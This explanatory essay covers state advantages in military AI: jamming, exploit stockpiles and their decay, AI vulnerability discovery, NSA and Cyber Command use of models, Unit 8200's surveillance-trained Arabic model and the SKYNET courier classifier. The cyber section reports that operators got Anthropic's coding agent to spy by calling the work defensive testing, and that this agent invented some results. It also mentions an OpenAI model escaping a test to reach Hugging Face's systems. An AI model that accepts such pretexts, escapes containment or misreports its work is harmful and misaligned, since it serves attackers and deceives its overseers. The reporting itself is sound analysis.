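People outside the military also work on the algorithms behind this technology. Cognitive radios, which sense free frequencies and switch to them, have civilian uses because they let more devices share a crowded spectrum. Haigh treats cognitive radio, cognitive radar and cognitive electronic warfare as three parts of one field, of which only the last has to handle adversaries. Simon Haykin presented the idea of cognitive radar at an open conference in 2003. *Fisher Information Approach for Masking the Sensing Plan* cites a published review of how jammers choose their actions, so research on the attacking side is public too. The basic physics is in the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (1997), which the Navy approved for public release.

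The opponents in the open research are much less realistic than the algorithms. In one scenario of *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design*, the jammer switches among three types of jamming in a fixed order. The jammer in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks* raises or lowers its detection threshold according to a rule that the researchers wrote. Beating such opponents shows that a learning algorithm can discover a simple hidden rule, but a foreign air-defence crew may not follow one. According to SwRI's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, methods that work directly on raw signals are also highly sensitive to changes in hardware and environment.

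Armed forces have recordings of real foreign radars, but less useful data than one might expect. Chris Rappa of BAE told Aviation Today that "there is not a giant repository of data on unknown radars". The relevant recordings are sparse, unlabelled and low-quality, and he said that commercial machine-learning approaches do not work well on them. Recordings of known radars help with a new one only as far as the two are similar, and an enemy who uses a war reserve mode is trying to make them differ.

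The most valuable archive would match enemy signals to the jamming that defeated them. Combat seldom shows which jamming worked, because the jamming crew cannot see the enemy's screen. On a test range, engineers can jam a real radar, sit beside its operator and record exactly when the target disappears. BAE's plan to test ARC against the best American radars would have produced this kind of data. No civilian laboratory could collect it without access to the same equipment, and private jamming is illegal in the United States. But a model trained on American radars would face domain shift against Chinese ones, much as Maven's detectors did outside the desert.

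A civilian team with the radar recordings and a test range could probably reproduce the algorithms quickly, since the companies that write them for the Pentagon use the same published methods. A rival military such as China's can record American radars from its own ships and aircraft and test jammers on its own ranges, so both sides may have a secret advantage against the other's equipment. If that advantage is stored in a trained network, it is a model lead, but the enemy could partly erase it overnight by loading new software into its radars.

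## Exploit stockpiles, network access and the cyber skill of frontier models

A software update can end an advantage in hacking as abruptly as it can end one in radar jamming, because a break-in that depends on a flaw stops working once the flaw is fixed. Unlike in radar jamming, companies have strong commercial reasons to search for software flaws, and their general models have become very good at it. A state that is still ahead in cyber operations must therefore have something the companies lack, or use their models in ways the companies are not allowed to.

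### What a cyber operation needs

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make a computer do what its owner never intended. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so installing every update on time doesn't protect against it. States want zero-days for their best-defended targets but don't need them for many others. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, mature cyber commands and intelligence organisations still mainly use known exploits, which work on anyone who has not installed the fix.

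An exploit only gets an attacker into a machine. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the think tank RAND, distinguishes it from an implant, the software that then stays on the machine and carries out the attacker's task. A service with implants in a foreign network has network access, a secret foothold that it may keep for years before using. The service also has to know which machines matter and what would happen if they stopped. It needs infrastructure, such as servers that conceal where an operation comes from and copies of the target's equipment to rehearse on. Its operators have to decide what to do next and when to give up. It also needs legal cover, because the same break-in is a crime when a company does it.

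| Input | What a frontier model can supply | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Much of the search, especially in software with public code | Flaws in foreign equipment that nobody has obtained |
| Exploits | Working code for many flaws | Certainty that the code will work on the real target |
| Network access | Help in entering weakly defended networks | A foothold that someone established years ago |
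| Target knowledge | Fast reading of public or stolen documents | Facts that nobody has collected |
| Infrastructure | Software to run it | Servers, money and equipment for rehearsals |
| Operators | Most of the routine steps | Responsibility for the political risk |
| Legal cover | Nothing | The authority to break in |

Ablon and Bogart note that Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, relied on four zero-days in Microsoft products. A frontier model might well find such flaws today. But Stuxnet's makers also had to learn how the target plant controlled its centrifuges and get their code into the plant, which had no internet connection. A model could not have done either from public documents.

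### How long zero-days used to last

The best figures on how quickly exploits stop being secret date from 2017, when people did most of the searching for vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 from a private group that they call BUSBY. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* places the group's members in the "gray and white markets", selling to governments and others. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying vulnerabilities had since become public and estimated that they stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter stayed secret for less than about 18 months and another quarter for more than 9.5 years, and no characteristic of a vulnerability reliably predicted how long it would last.

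Ablon and Bogart also found that in the median year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile. This is lower than the 6.9-year average life implies. That average comes from a model in which the risk of discovery stays constant, and under that model a stockpile would lose about 13.5% of its exploits each year. Their estimate that half of the exploits become public within 5.07 years also fits the higher rate better. The 5.7% is probably lower because a few bad years hardly affect a median, and because it covers exploits, such as those of uncertain status, that the lifetime estimate left out.

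Stockpiles also shrink when developers rewrite code and unknowingly remove a flaw, as they had in the current versions of products affected by 21 of the 207 vulnerabilities. Another 13 were in products whose makers no longer issued updates, so nobody was going to fix them. The sample came from a single skilled group. Nine of its exploits relied on purchases from outsiders, and seven of those became public, after less than 18 months on average. A different RAND study gives shorter lives for flaws in general, with averages of about three years for those in IT infrastructure.

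*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software makers' own records and found more rediscovery than earlier studies had. It covered 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all serious, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Overall, 12.7% had reports from at least two independent finders, with shares ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. The OpenSSL figure is almost certainly too low, because OpenSSL's records credit only one of the two teams that found Heartbleed, its most notorious flaw, within days of each other in 2014.

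The 12.7% is not an annual rate, and it could be too low or too high for a secret stockpile. It could be too low because few people report a flaw once a fix is out, whereas others can rediscover a flaw that an agency keeps secret for years. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the second reports arrived within a month of the first. The figure could be too high because bounty hunters concentrate on popular software and may find the easier flaws repeatedly. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe vulnerabilities had more than one finder, compared with 28.1% in the next category down. The study's first version suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be rediscoveries of flaws that the US government kept secret, but Herr and colleagues cut their thought experiment about intelligence agencies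 from the revised version.

Neither study can detect when a rival service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. The only direct evidence of such overlap comes from the hacking tools stolen from the NSA and published by the Shadow Brokers. Others had already found one of the five serious vulnerabilities in that leak, and the software's maker had patched it. Herr and colleagues warn against treating this as a 20% rediscovery rate, because nobody outside the agency knows how much of its stockpile leaked.

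### Five years of decay

Suppose that an agency has 100 equally useful exploits and adds no more, and that outsiders expose a constant fraction r of the remaining ones each year. The share left after t years is:

Share left = (1 − r)^t

If the agency loses 5.7% of its exploits a year, it keeps about 75% (0.943^5) after five years. At 20% a year it keeps 33%, and at 50% only 3%. The 75% figure is optimistic even for the period Ablon and Bogart studied, since their survival estimate implies that about half the exploits would be gone within five years.

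An agency that keeps finding exploits can offset the loss. If it adds ten a year, the stockpile eventually settles at 10 ÷ r, where r is the annual loss rate, because at that size each year's losses equal the additions.

| Exposed each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Stockpile that ten new exploits a year can maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 75% | 175 |
| 13.5% | 87% | 48% | 74 |
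| 20% | 80% | 33% | 50 |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 20 |

When exploits stop working sooner, an early start matters less and the speed of finding new flaws matters more. If an agency loses 5.7% of its stockpile a year, it can rely for years on exploits from a productive decade. If it loses 50% a year, almost all its working exploits are recent, and a newcomer with equally good researchers could build a stockpile nearly as large within three or four years.

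### What AI bug-finding does to the rate

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it gave only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's researchers used the model over several weeks to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic says that the model found nearly all of them without human steering. Carlini and colleagues say that the company did not train it specifically for this, and they attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

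The jump from the previous model was largest in writing exploits. The older Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit for already-patched flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for exploits in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. BUSBY's specialists needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, although their customers may have demanded more reliable ones.

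These are a company's claims about its own product, and outsiders could check few of them at the time because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues published digital fingerprints of some unreleased findings so they could later prove they already had them. They also hired professionals to review 198 of the model's reports, and the reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

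Several details of this work suggest that r will rise. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years despite heavy automated testing. Flaws that survive this long give a stockpile its long average life. The search was also cheap, since a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The researchers told each copy of the model to start from a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. If copies of one model tend to find the same flaws, an intelligence agency and a software company that both use it will tend to as well.

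The rise may be smaller than the discoveries suggest, because a flaw keeps its value to an attacker until someone fixes it and the target installs the fix. In April, fixes lagged far behind discoveries. Software makers can also scan only the code they have, so a flaw in a Chinese air-defence computer or an abandoned industrial controller is much less likely to be found by Mythos and fixed than one in Firefox. Meanwhile, people who can barely program are using AI to write software, and Woodward and Rogoyski, University of Surrey academics, warn in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that poor code of this kind is entering company systems. Flaws in this new code will replace some of those that are fixed.

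A single wave of discoveries would also do less damage than a permanently higher rate. Suppose that AI searches expose 40% of a stockpile in one year and the rate then returns to 5.7%. The agency would still have 47% of its stockpile after five years, compared with 3% if it lost half of the remainder every year. Nobody has published a rediscovery rate for the period since Mythos, so the 20% and 50% in the example are illustrations, not forecasts.

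The agency can use the same models to find replacements. If AI raised its output from ten exploits a year to a hundred, it could maintain a stockpile of 200 even at a 50% annual loss rate, which is more than it had at 5.7%. It could also run a model on software with a flaw it has kept secret, to learn whether others are likely to find the flaw, and then use or disclose it before they do.

A higher r should also change what the US government does with the flaws it finds. In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several agencies decide whether to keep a flaw secret or report it to the software's maker. Lawfare argued that if rediscovery is rare and flaws last a long time, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. If rediscovery is frequent, keeping a flaw secret is less useful and leaves more of the country's own computers open to attack. Morgan Adamski, a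 former executive director of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence force, expects "a real equity conversation" about this. She told reporters that the US must be able to defend its own infrastructure against whatever it exploits in an adversary's network, according to Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*.

### Simulated break-ins

Finding a flaw in a program is a much smaller task than attacking a whole network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on the larger task using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks step by step. One range simulates a company network in which gaining full control takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

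Woodward and Rogoyski summarise results that AISI published with its American counterpart in July 2026. The leading American models reached step 28.5 of an attack on average, and the strongest completed the whole attack in six or seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The gap was wider in a test of writing exploits for 41 recent flaws in a browser component. The best American models achieved the most severe outcome on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not get the same results.

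Progress had already been fast. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that in 18 months the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. An attempt cost about £65, and no public model completed the whole attack. The March and July figures may come from different simulations, but they clearly show improvement. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) adds that AISI judged Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before.

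Results from the ranges provide little evidence of how models would perform against the targets that matter most to an intelligence service. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the network breached in the July result as a "weakly defended enterprise network". The National Cyber Security Centre found that the models were fairly easy to detect. A criminal who attacks a thousand companies may accept that, but it would ruin an operation against one ministry. But models have also entered real networks. In July, OpenAI's broke out of a test and reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

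### Chinese operators and Claude

A state group used a commercial model for espionage before Mythos existed. In September 2025 Anthropic detected the campaign, which it calls GTG-1002 and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators built a system around Anthropic's coding agent and got it to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing. The agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, with people stepping in at only a few decision points.

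A few of the intrusions succeeded. The group's other tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. The model sometimes exaggerated or invented results, so the operators had to check them. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. GTG-1002 is therefore evidence that a model can replace many operators, but not that it can break into previously secure networks.

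A model available to civilians was enough for the group's campaign. The model came from Anthropic, an American company, which could therefore detect the campaign. A Chinese intelligence service could avoid this by running a model such as Kimi K3 on its own computers, though that model would be somewhat less skilled. A state that rents a model from a foreign company risks being watched or cut off. The most sophisticated services would probably not risk losing valuable access to a network this way, so the campaigns that companies catch may be the less careful ones.

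### The NSA and Cyber Command

The NSA was among roughly 40 organisations with early access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop*, which cites two sources. It had access even though its parent, the Department of Defense, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios could not establish how the agency used the model, but reported that other organisations mostly used it to look for flaws in their own systems.

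According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, the Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. The Decoder says that Mythos could be used to break into networks in China or Iran, and that it is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations. Semafor repeated the hacking claim without naming a source of its own, so its report is not independent confirmation.

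"Adapt" could mean connecting Mythos to the NSA's tools and files, which would give the agency a system lead, or training it on records of past intrusions, which could give it a model lead. Such records would be unusually good training data because an operator normally finds out whether an attempted break-in worked, whereas a jammer crew cannot see the enemy's screen. The public reports don't show that anyone has trained Mythos on these records.

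Cyber Command was also trying to catch up with the companies. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, announced a joint task force in an internal email, according to a Politico report summarised in The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The task force is to assess how models from OpenAI, Google and other companies can run safely on the most highly classified networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise. Politico's sources said the task force was a response to new models that find vulnerabilities faster than the best human hackers.

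Cyber Command received its first dedicated AI funding only in 2026. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, the command's chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, described a system that lets operators swap one model for another, including an open-source Chinese one. He said that existing military rules cover the danger of hitting hospitals and schools, and that the command would never release a tool without human oversight. The model in the Maven Smart System is also replaceable. OpenAI, which has announced models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos, was offering government offices a competing product, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Former military leaders told Axios that the bigger challenge is putting models to use quickly.

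### The test on classified systems

At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described a test of Mythos on the US government's own classified networks. He said he had heard from Rudd that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours".

The Next Web reports that an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account. The official said intelligence agencies had run the model against their own systems in an authorised exercise, and that within hours it had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems. The official did not say that the model exploited them or that an outsider got in.

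The accounts differ on whether Mythos broke into systems or only found flaws in them. Warner was repeating a conversation to argue that the government should require tests of frontier models before release, and a vivid example helps that argument. The official may have wanted to calm people. Rudd could settle the matter, but neither he nor Anthropic has published the results. Until someone does, the safer reading is that Mythos found flaws quickly and that it is uncertain whether it broke in.

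Even Warner's version would not show that a foreign attacker could do the same. Classified networks have no ordinary connection to the internet, so the testers presumably had to place the model inside or give it a way in. A foreign attacker would have to gain that access first. If the account is right, models like Mythos make secret access more valuable, because an intelligence service that already has a hidden foothold in an isolated network could do far more with it.

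### Does the state own its edge or rent it?

Those who think governments still lead can point out that public tests cover little of a hard operation. The target is an isolated, well-guarded network, and a noisy failure would alert its defenders. Entry may depend on a foothold gained years ago, which can survive a patch because fixing the original flaw does not evict an intruder who is already inside. The Flame spyware is a precedent, since its makers' success depended more on access than on better mathematics. If mature services mainly use known exploits, a large supply of new zero-days changes their hardest work less than it seems to. On this view, every country will soon have frontier models, and the lead belongs to those with access to the networks they want to attack.

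The opposing argument is that intelligence agencies no longer control the scarcest skill, which is finding software flaws. Goldstein, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that only the AI industry, not the government, can contain the risks of what may be the most devastating cyberweapon ever. If skill at finding flaws comes from general progress in AI, an agency cannot match it without training a frontier model of its own. The NSA's reliance on visiting engineers is consistent with this. Anthropic has also given Mythos to companies whose products the NSA's foreign targets use. Early recipients included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and the programme later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to The Decoder. Once these companies fix a flaw, the NSA can no longer exploit it on updated machines.

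Events in June 2026 showed how unreliable access to rented models can be. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, and the company disabled them for everyone because it could not quickly tell its users apart. That month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, a newer version of Mythos, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The Next Web wrote at about the same time that the NSA had permission to keep using Mythos on classified networks, so the loss was probably partial. Goldstein's argument needs correcting because the government, though it cannot build these models, can control who uses them and managed to shut them off within days.

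If Washington uses that power to let the NSA use a model while keeping it from everyone else, the agency is ahead until a rival produces an equivalent. Anthropic estimated that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months, and Semafor put the best open models less than a year behind. Kimi K3's results in July suggest that the gap was still large for exploit writing but closing for network attacks. Such a lead lasts months, much less than the roughly 16 years that differential cryptanalysis stayed secret.

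A state's advantage over civilians therefore depends on the target. A state attacking an ordinary company with poor defences has little advantage over a criminal with a strong model, apart from legal cover. Against a foreign military's isolated network, a state probably has a large lead in overall system capability, because it can combine a rented model with access and target knowledge that no civilian may lawfully acquire. China and Russia can do the same, so this lead is more over civilians than over rival states.

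How long that lead lasts depends on how long the footholds survive. RAND estimated a lifespan of 6.9 years for exploits, but there is no public estimate for footholds. Defenders can use frontier models to search their own networks for intruders as well as flaws. If they get good at finding intruders, an intelligence service could lose access that took years to establish, and even with a new exploit it would have to start again from outside the network.

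## Models trained on intercepted communications

Much of what an intelligence service takes from a foreign network is other people's messages. Signals intelligence covers these communications, from phone calls to military radio, as well as other transmissions such as radar pulses. A call's content is what the two people say, while its metadata records which phones took part, when, for how long, and which masts they used, which shows roughly where each phone was. No company may lawfully tap a population's phone calls to train a model, so an agency has potential training data that no civilian laboratory can buy.

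### From recording to suspect

Speech recognition turns recordings into text, and translation puts the text into a language the analysts read. A neural network identifies speakers by reducing a voice sample to a list of numbers and comparing it with the lists for known speakers, so an agency can recognise someone who has changed phones. Search software finds calls that mention a name or a place. Network analysis maps the calls between phones to find people one or two links away from a suspect. Other software scores everyone in the data and flags those who resemble known suspects.

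The NSA worked on these tasks long before chatbots existed. Democracy Now! reported in 2015 that NSA analysts had built a tool they called "Google for Voice" nearly a decade earlier and used it in Iraq, Afghanistan and Mexico. Apple didn't add its voice assistant Siri to the iPhone until 2011, so the NSA may have been years ahead in searching phone calls. But The Intercept's reporting, excerpted in Longreads (2015), describes later advances in secret systems as the same kind as those in commercial products at the time.

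Outsiders could not check who was ahead in speech recognition. DARPA had openly funded the research since the early 1970s, but Britain's GCHQ complained in 2009 that the results of DARPA's evaluations were not public, according to The Intercept (2015). Steve Young, a Cambridge professor, told The Intercept that academics without NSA clearance were "not going to get close to the real data".

### Unit 8200's Arabic model

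The clearest public case of a model trained on intercepted communications comes from Israel. In March 2025, The Guardian's *Israeli military reservists using expertise gained at Google, Meta and Microsoft* revealed that Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence service, had trained a large language model on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. +972 Magazine, The Guardian's partner in the investigation, published *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, which cites three Israeli security sources and a public lecture by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader.

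Sayedoff said the army set up a team when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The unit asked OpenAI for direct access to its model so it could run it on an internal system with no outside connection, but OpenAI refused. He also said existing models could process only standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents. Palestinians speak a dialect with different everyday words and grammar. For example, "What do you want?" is roughly *madha turid* in standard Arabic and *shu biddak* in Palestinian speech.

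A model learns such differences from examples, but one of +972's sources said the internet doesn't have enough transcripts of phone conversations or WhatsApp chats. Even intercepts with no value to an analyst were therefore useful as examples of how people talk, such as a message in which one person tells another to come outside because they are waiting by the school.

The unit had the data but lacked the skill to use it, and the project made little progress until October 2023, when the Gaza war brought in reservists who worked on language models at large technology companies. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees took part during their reserve duty.

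One source put the training data at 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. At 450 words per call (three minutes at 150 words a minute), that would take about 220 million calls. +972 mentions "millions" of conversations, and ten million calls of that length would supply under 5% of the total. The unit therefore either used far more calls than +972's report suggests or got most of the words elsewhere. Sayedoff's statement that the team collected all the Arabic data Israel had ever held fits the second explanation, but the first is also possible. The unit has stored recordings of millions of Palestinian calls a day on Microsoft's cloud since 2022, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. At two million a day, it would collect 220 million calls in less than four months.

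It was unclear in March 2025 whether the army had put the large model into use. The army already had smaller models that transcribed calls, translated them into Hebrew and picked out people who expressed anger at the occupation. The Jerusalem Post reports that the large model also learned Lebanese dialects. That is consistent with Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, which summarises New York Times reporting on an Arabic chatbot that analysed public reactions after Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in September 2024. Officers told the New York Times that the chatbot missed modern slang and sometimes returned photographs of pipes instead of guns. The chatbot may be the large model or an earlier version of it.

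Later reports have covered the surrounding systems more than the model. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after finding evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report on the stored calls. Al Jazeera (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, reported in April on a military cloud that transcribes radio traffic and helps plan attacks in Lebanon and Iran. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 until 2024, has started a private AI company that is seeking government contracts, according to The Yeshiva World's *Commander During Oct. 7 Massacre Launches AI Firm Seeking Government Contracts* (2026). In September 2026 the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk (2026) reported on an AI system called Yanai that follows Palestinians' movements in the West Bank, though it is unclear whether it uses a language model.

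### Civilian models and spoken Arabic

Sayedoff's complaint about existing models was probably too strong even in 2022. That July, Meta released NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, including South Levantine Arabic, the dialect group that includes Palestinian. But NLLB-200 translated written text, and phone calls are harder to translate. The leading open speech models did poorly on *Casablanca*, a 2024 collection of transcribed television dialogue in eight Arabic dialects, including Palestinian.

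Civilian speech recognition has since spread to far more languages. Meta's Omnilingual ASR, released in November 2025, transcribes over 1,600 of them, and users can add another with a few recorded examples. Meta says the system gets fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of these languages. At a 10% error rate, about 41% of five-letter words would contain at least one wrong character if the errors fell at random. Real errors cluster, so the share would be lower, but an analyst searching for a surname could still miss many of the calls that mention it.

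Civilian developers can also match the quantity of text. Jais, a model built in Abu Dhabi in 2023, was trained on 116 billion tokens of Arabic without any intercepts. Falcon-H1 Arabic, which another Abu Dhabi institute released in January 2026, is meant to handle Levantine and other regional dialects as well as standard Arabic. But civilian developers lack large collections of private conversation. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes research data, has offered recordings of volunteers' phone calls in Levantine Arabic since at least 2005, but only thousands of them.

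Nobody has published a comparison between Unit 8200's model and any of these. Its training data probably gave it an early lead in understanding Palestinian phone calls, but that lead has probably shrunk as general models learn more dialect from social media. The unit also has less reason to build its own model than it did in 2022, because it can now download a strong open-weight model, run it offline and fine-tune it on the intercepts. If it keeps the older model, a newer general one could outperform it, as GPT-4 outperformed BloombergGPT on most financial tasks.

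The intercepts also contain facts about particular people, which no general model will learn from public text. Goshen told +972 that the main benefit of a language model for an agency is finding information scattered across many sources, such as whether two people have ever met. An ordinary commercial model connected to the archive could do much of this, and it could also search calls made since it was trained. This part of the advantage is a system lead that lasts as long as the agency keeps collecting.

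### SKYNET and the search for couriers

Flagging suspects is harder than transcribing their calls because the people an agency wants are rare. The best public example is SKYNET, an NSA programme that looked for al-Qaeda couriers using metadata from Pakistani phone records rather than what people said. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides from June 2012 that describe an early experiment.

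The analysts started with seven phone identities known to belong to couriers, each a pairing of a phone number with a SIM card, and looked for similar ones among about 55 million identities seen in Pakistan. Software calculated 80 features of how each identity's user travelled and used the phone. A second set of slides published by The Intercept lists signs such as overnight trips, frequent changes of SIM card and receiving calls but never making them.

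The most successful method was a random forest, which combines the votes of a collection of decision trees that each apply a series of tests to the features. The analysts tested it by leaving out each of the seven couriers in turn, training the forest on the other six and on random Pakistani phones, and checking how highly the missing courier scored. At a threshold where the forest missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. Adding phone identities from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" reduced this to 0.008%.

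Even these low rates produce many false positives when they apply to 55 million identities. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that at 0.18%, the forest would wrongly flag about 99,000. At 0.008%, it would wrongly flag about 4,400. The precision, here the share of flagged phones that belong to couriers, depends on how many couriers there are.

The slides do not give the number of couriers. If there were 100 courier phones, the forest would flag 50 of them. Even at the lower false-positive rate, it would also flag 4,400 innocent phones, so only about one flag in 90 would be correct.

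| Courier phones in Pakistan | Found (half) | Correct flags at 0.18% | Correct flags at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. A better model helps, but if 100 of the phones belong to couriers, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half the flags to be correct.

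The measured rates are also uncertain. The ACLU's copy of the slides shows that they come from a test on 100,000 random phone identities, so 0.008% means eight phones. Sampling error alone means the true total for Pakistan could be anywhere from about 2,000 to 9,000. Seven couriers are too few to measure a miss rate with any precision. The slides also report the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by each hidden courier's place in the ranking. A higher value is better, but it fell from about 1/10 to 1/14 when the analysts added the extra training data. A value of 1/14 could result from one courier in second place and six far down the list. Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group told SC Magazine that random forests are a good method but that the NSA's training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate.

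Of the 500 identities the forest scored highest, the NSA was already monitoring 21, while a random selection would have included fewer than one. This is weaker evidence of the forest's accuracy than it appears, because the NSA monitored people for many reasons. According to The Intercept (2015), the high scorers included members of Pakistan's intelligence service.

The highest-scoring identity that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies. He already had a number on a terrorist watch list, so the label probably came from an earlier file. A reporter who visits militants travels much as a courier does, so more phone records of the same kind might not distinguish the two.

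### What the slides leave open

Some commentators concluded that SKYNET had sent drones after innocent people, but the slides do not support this. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises the best-known version of the claim, from the technology site Ars Technica. The slides describe the results as preliminary and do not mention a strike or an arrest. The 99,000 figure comes from applying the error rate to the whole population, whereas the analysts looked at the top of a ranked list. The second set of slides also includes a step where a person evaluates the travel reports.

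Zaidan sued the US government, arguing that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to be killed. *Zaidan v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, June 2018) dismissed his part of the case, calling the link between SKYNET and the kill list "mere speculation". He had not alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been the target of a strike. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) explains that the judge was not persuaded that everyone in an intelligence database is also on the kill list. She ruled only on whether Zaidan's allegations were plausible, so the decision does not establish what the NSA had done. The agency declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it uses SKYNET's results, so whether the program contributed to any strike remains unknown.

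### The model or the collection?

There is a good case that the danger comes from intercepting communications rather than from the model trained on them. More than a decade ago, former Unit 8200 soldiers testified that they had monitored civilians for information to use for blackmail, such as debts, illnesses and sexual orientation. They did this without a language model. Without the intercepts, the unit's model would be much like other Arabic chatbots.

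A recording does little harm if nobody has time to listen to it. Two million three-minute calls a day amount to 100,000 hours of speech, which would take 12,500 people eight hours each to hear. Transcription and search remove that limit. Jennifer Granick, a civil-liberties lawyer at Stanford, said of the NSA in Stanford CIS's *How the NSA Converts Spoken Words Into Searchable Text* that "the economics of surveillance have totally changed". Ordinary speech recognition is enough for this, so an agency with a large archive becomes more dangerous as civilian models improve, even if its own models are never ahead.

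+972's sources describe this happening in the West Bank. Commanders who don't know Arabic can read intercepts in Hebrew and choose whom to arrest, and the sources say arrests became much more frequent. One said that a division commander sometimes simply wants 100 arrests a month. Israel can hold people without charge on a vague suspicion, so the army faces few consequences for a wrong flag and has little reason to fix the base-rate problem. The army did not answer specific questions but said a rigorous process ensures the greatest possible accuracy.

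Most of the harm in these accounts is detention and loss of privacy. Intercepts contribute to mass killing mainly when an army uses them to draw up target lists. The trained model adds another danger, because someone who stole its weights might recover fragments of private conversations without access to the archive of intercepts.

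## State influence operations and cognitive-domain warfare

An intelligence service that can read a population's messages may also want to change what those people believe. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines a covert influence operation as a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics by people who hide who they are or what they want. Companies and political groups run such operations too, so a state has a narrow lead only if it can change minds or decisions better than an advertising agency using a commercial chatbot.

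### What China's military means by the cognitive domain

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), calls its approach to influence operations "cognitive domain operations". *Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019) describes this as a new form of psychological warfare that uses information to influence how an adversary thinks, from public opinion in peacetime to decisions in war. American military thinking inspired much of the PLA's concept.

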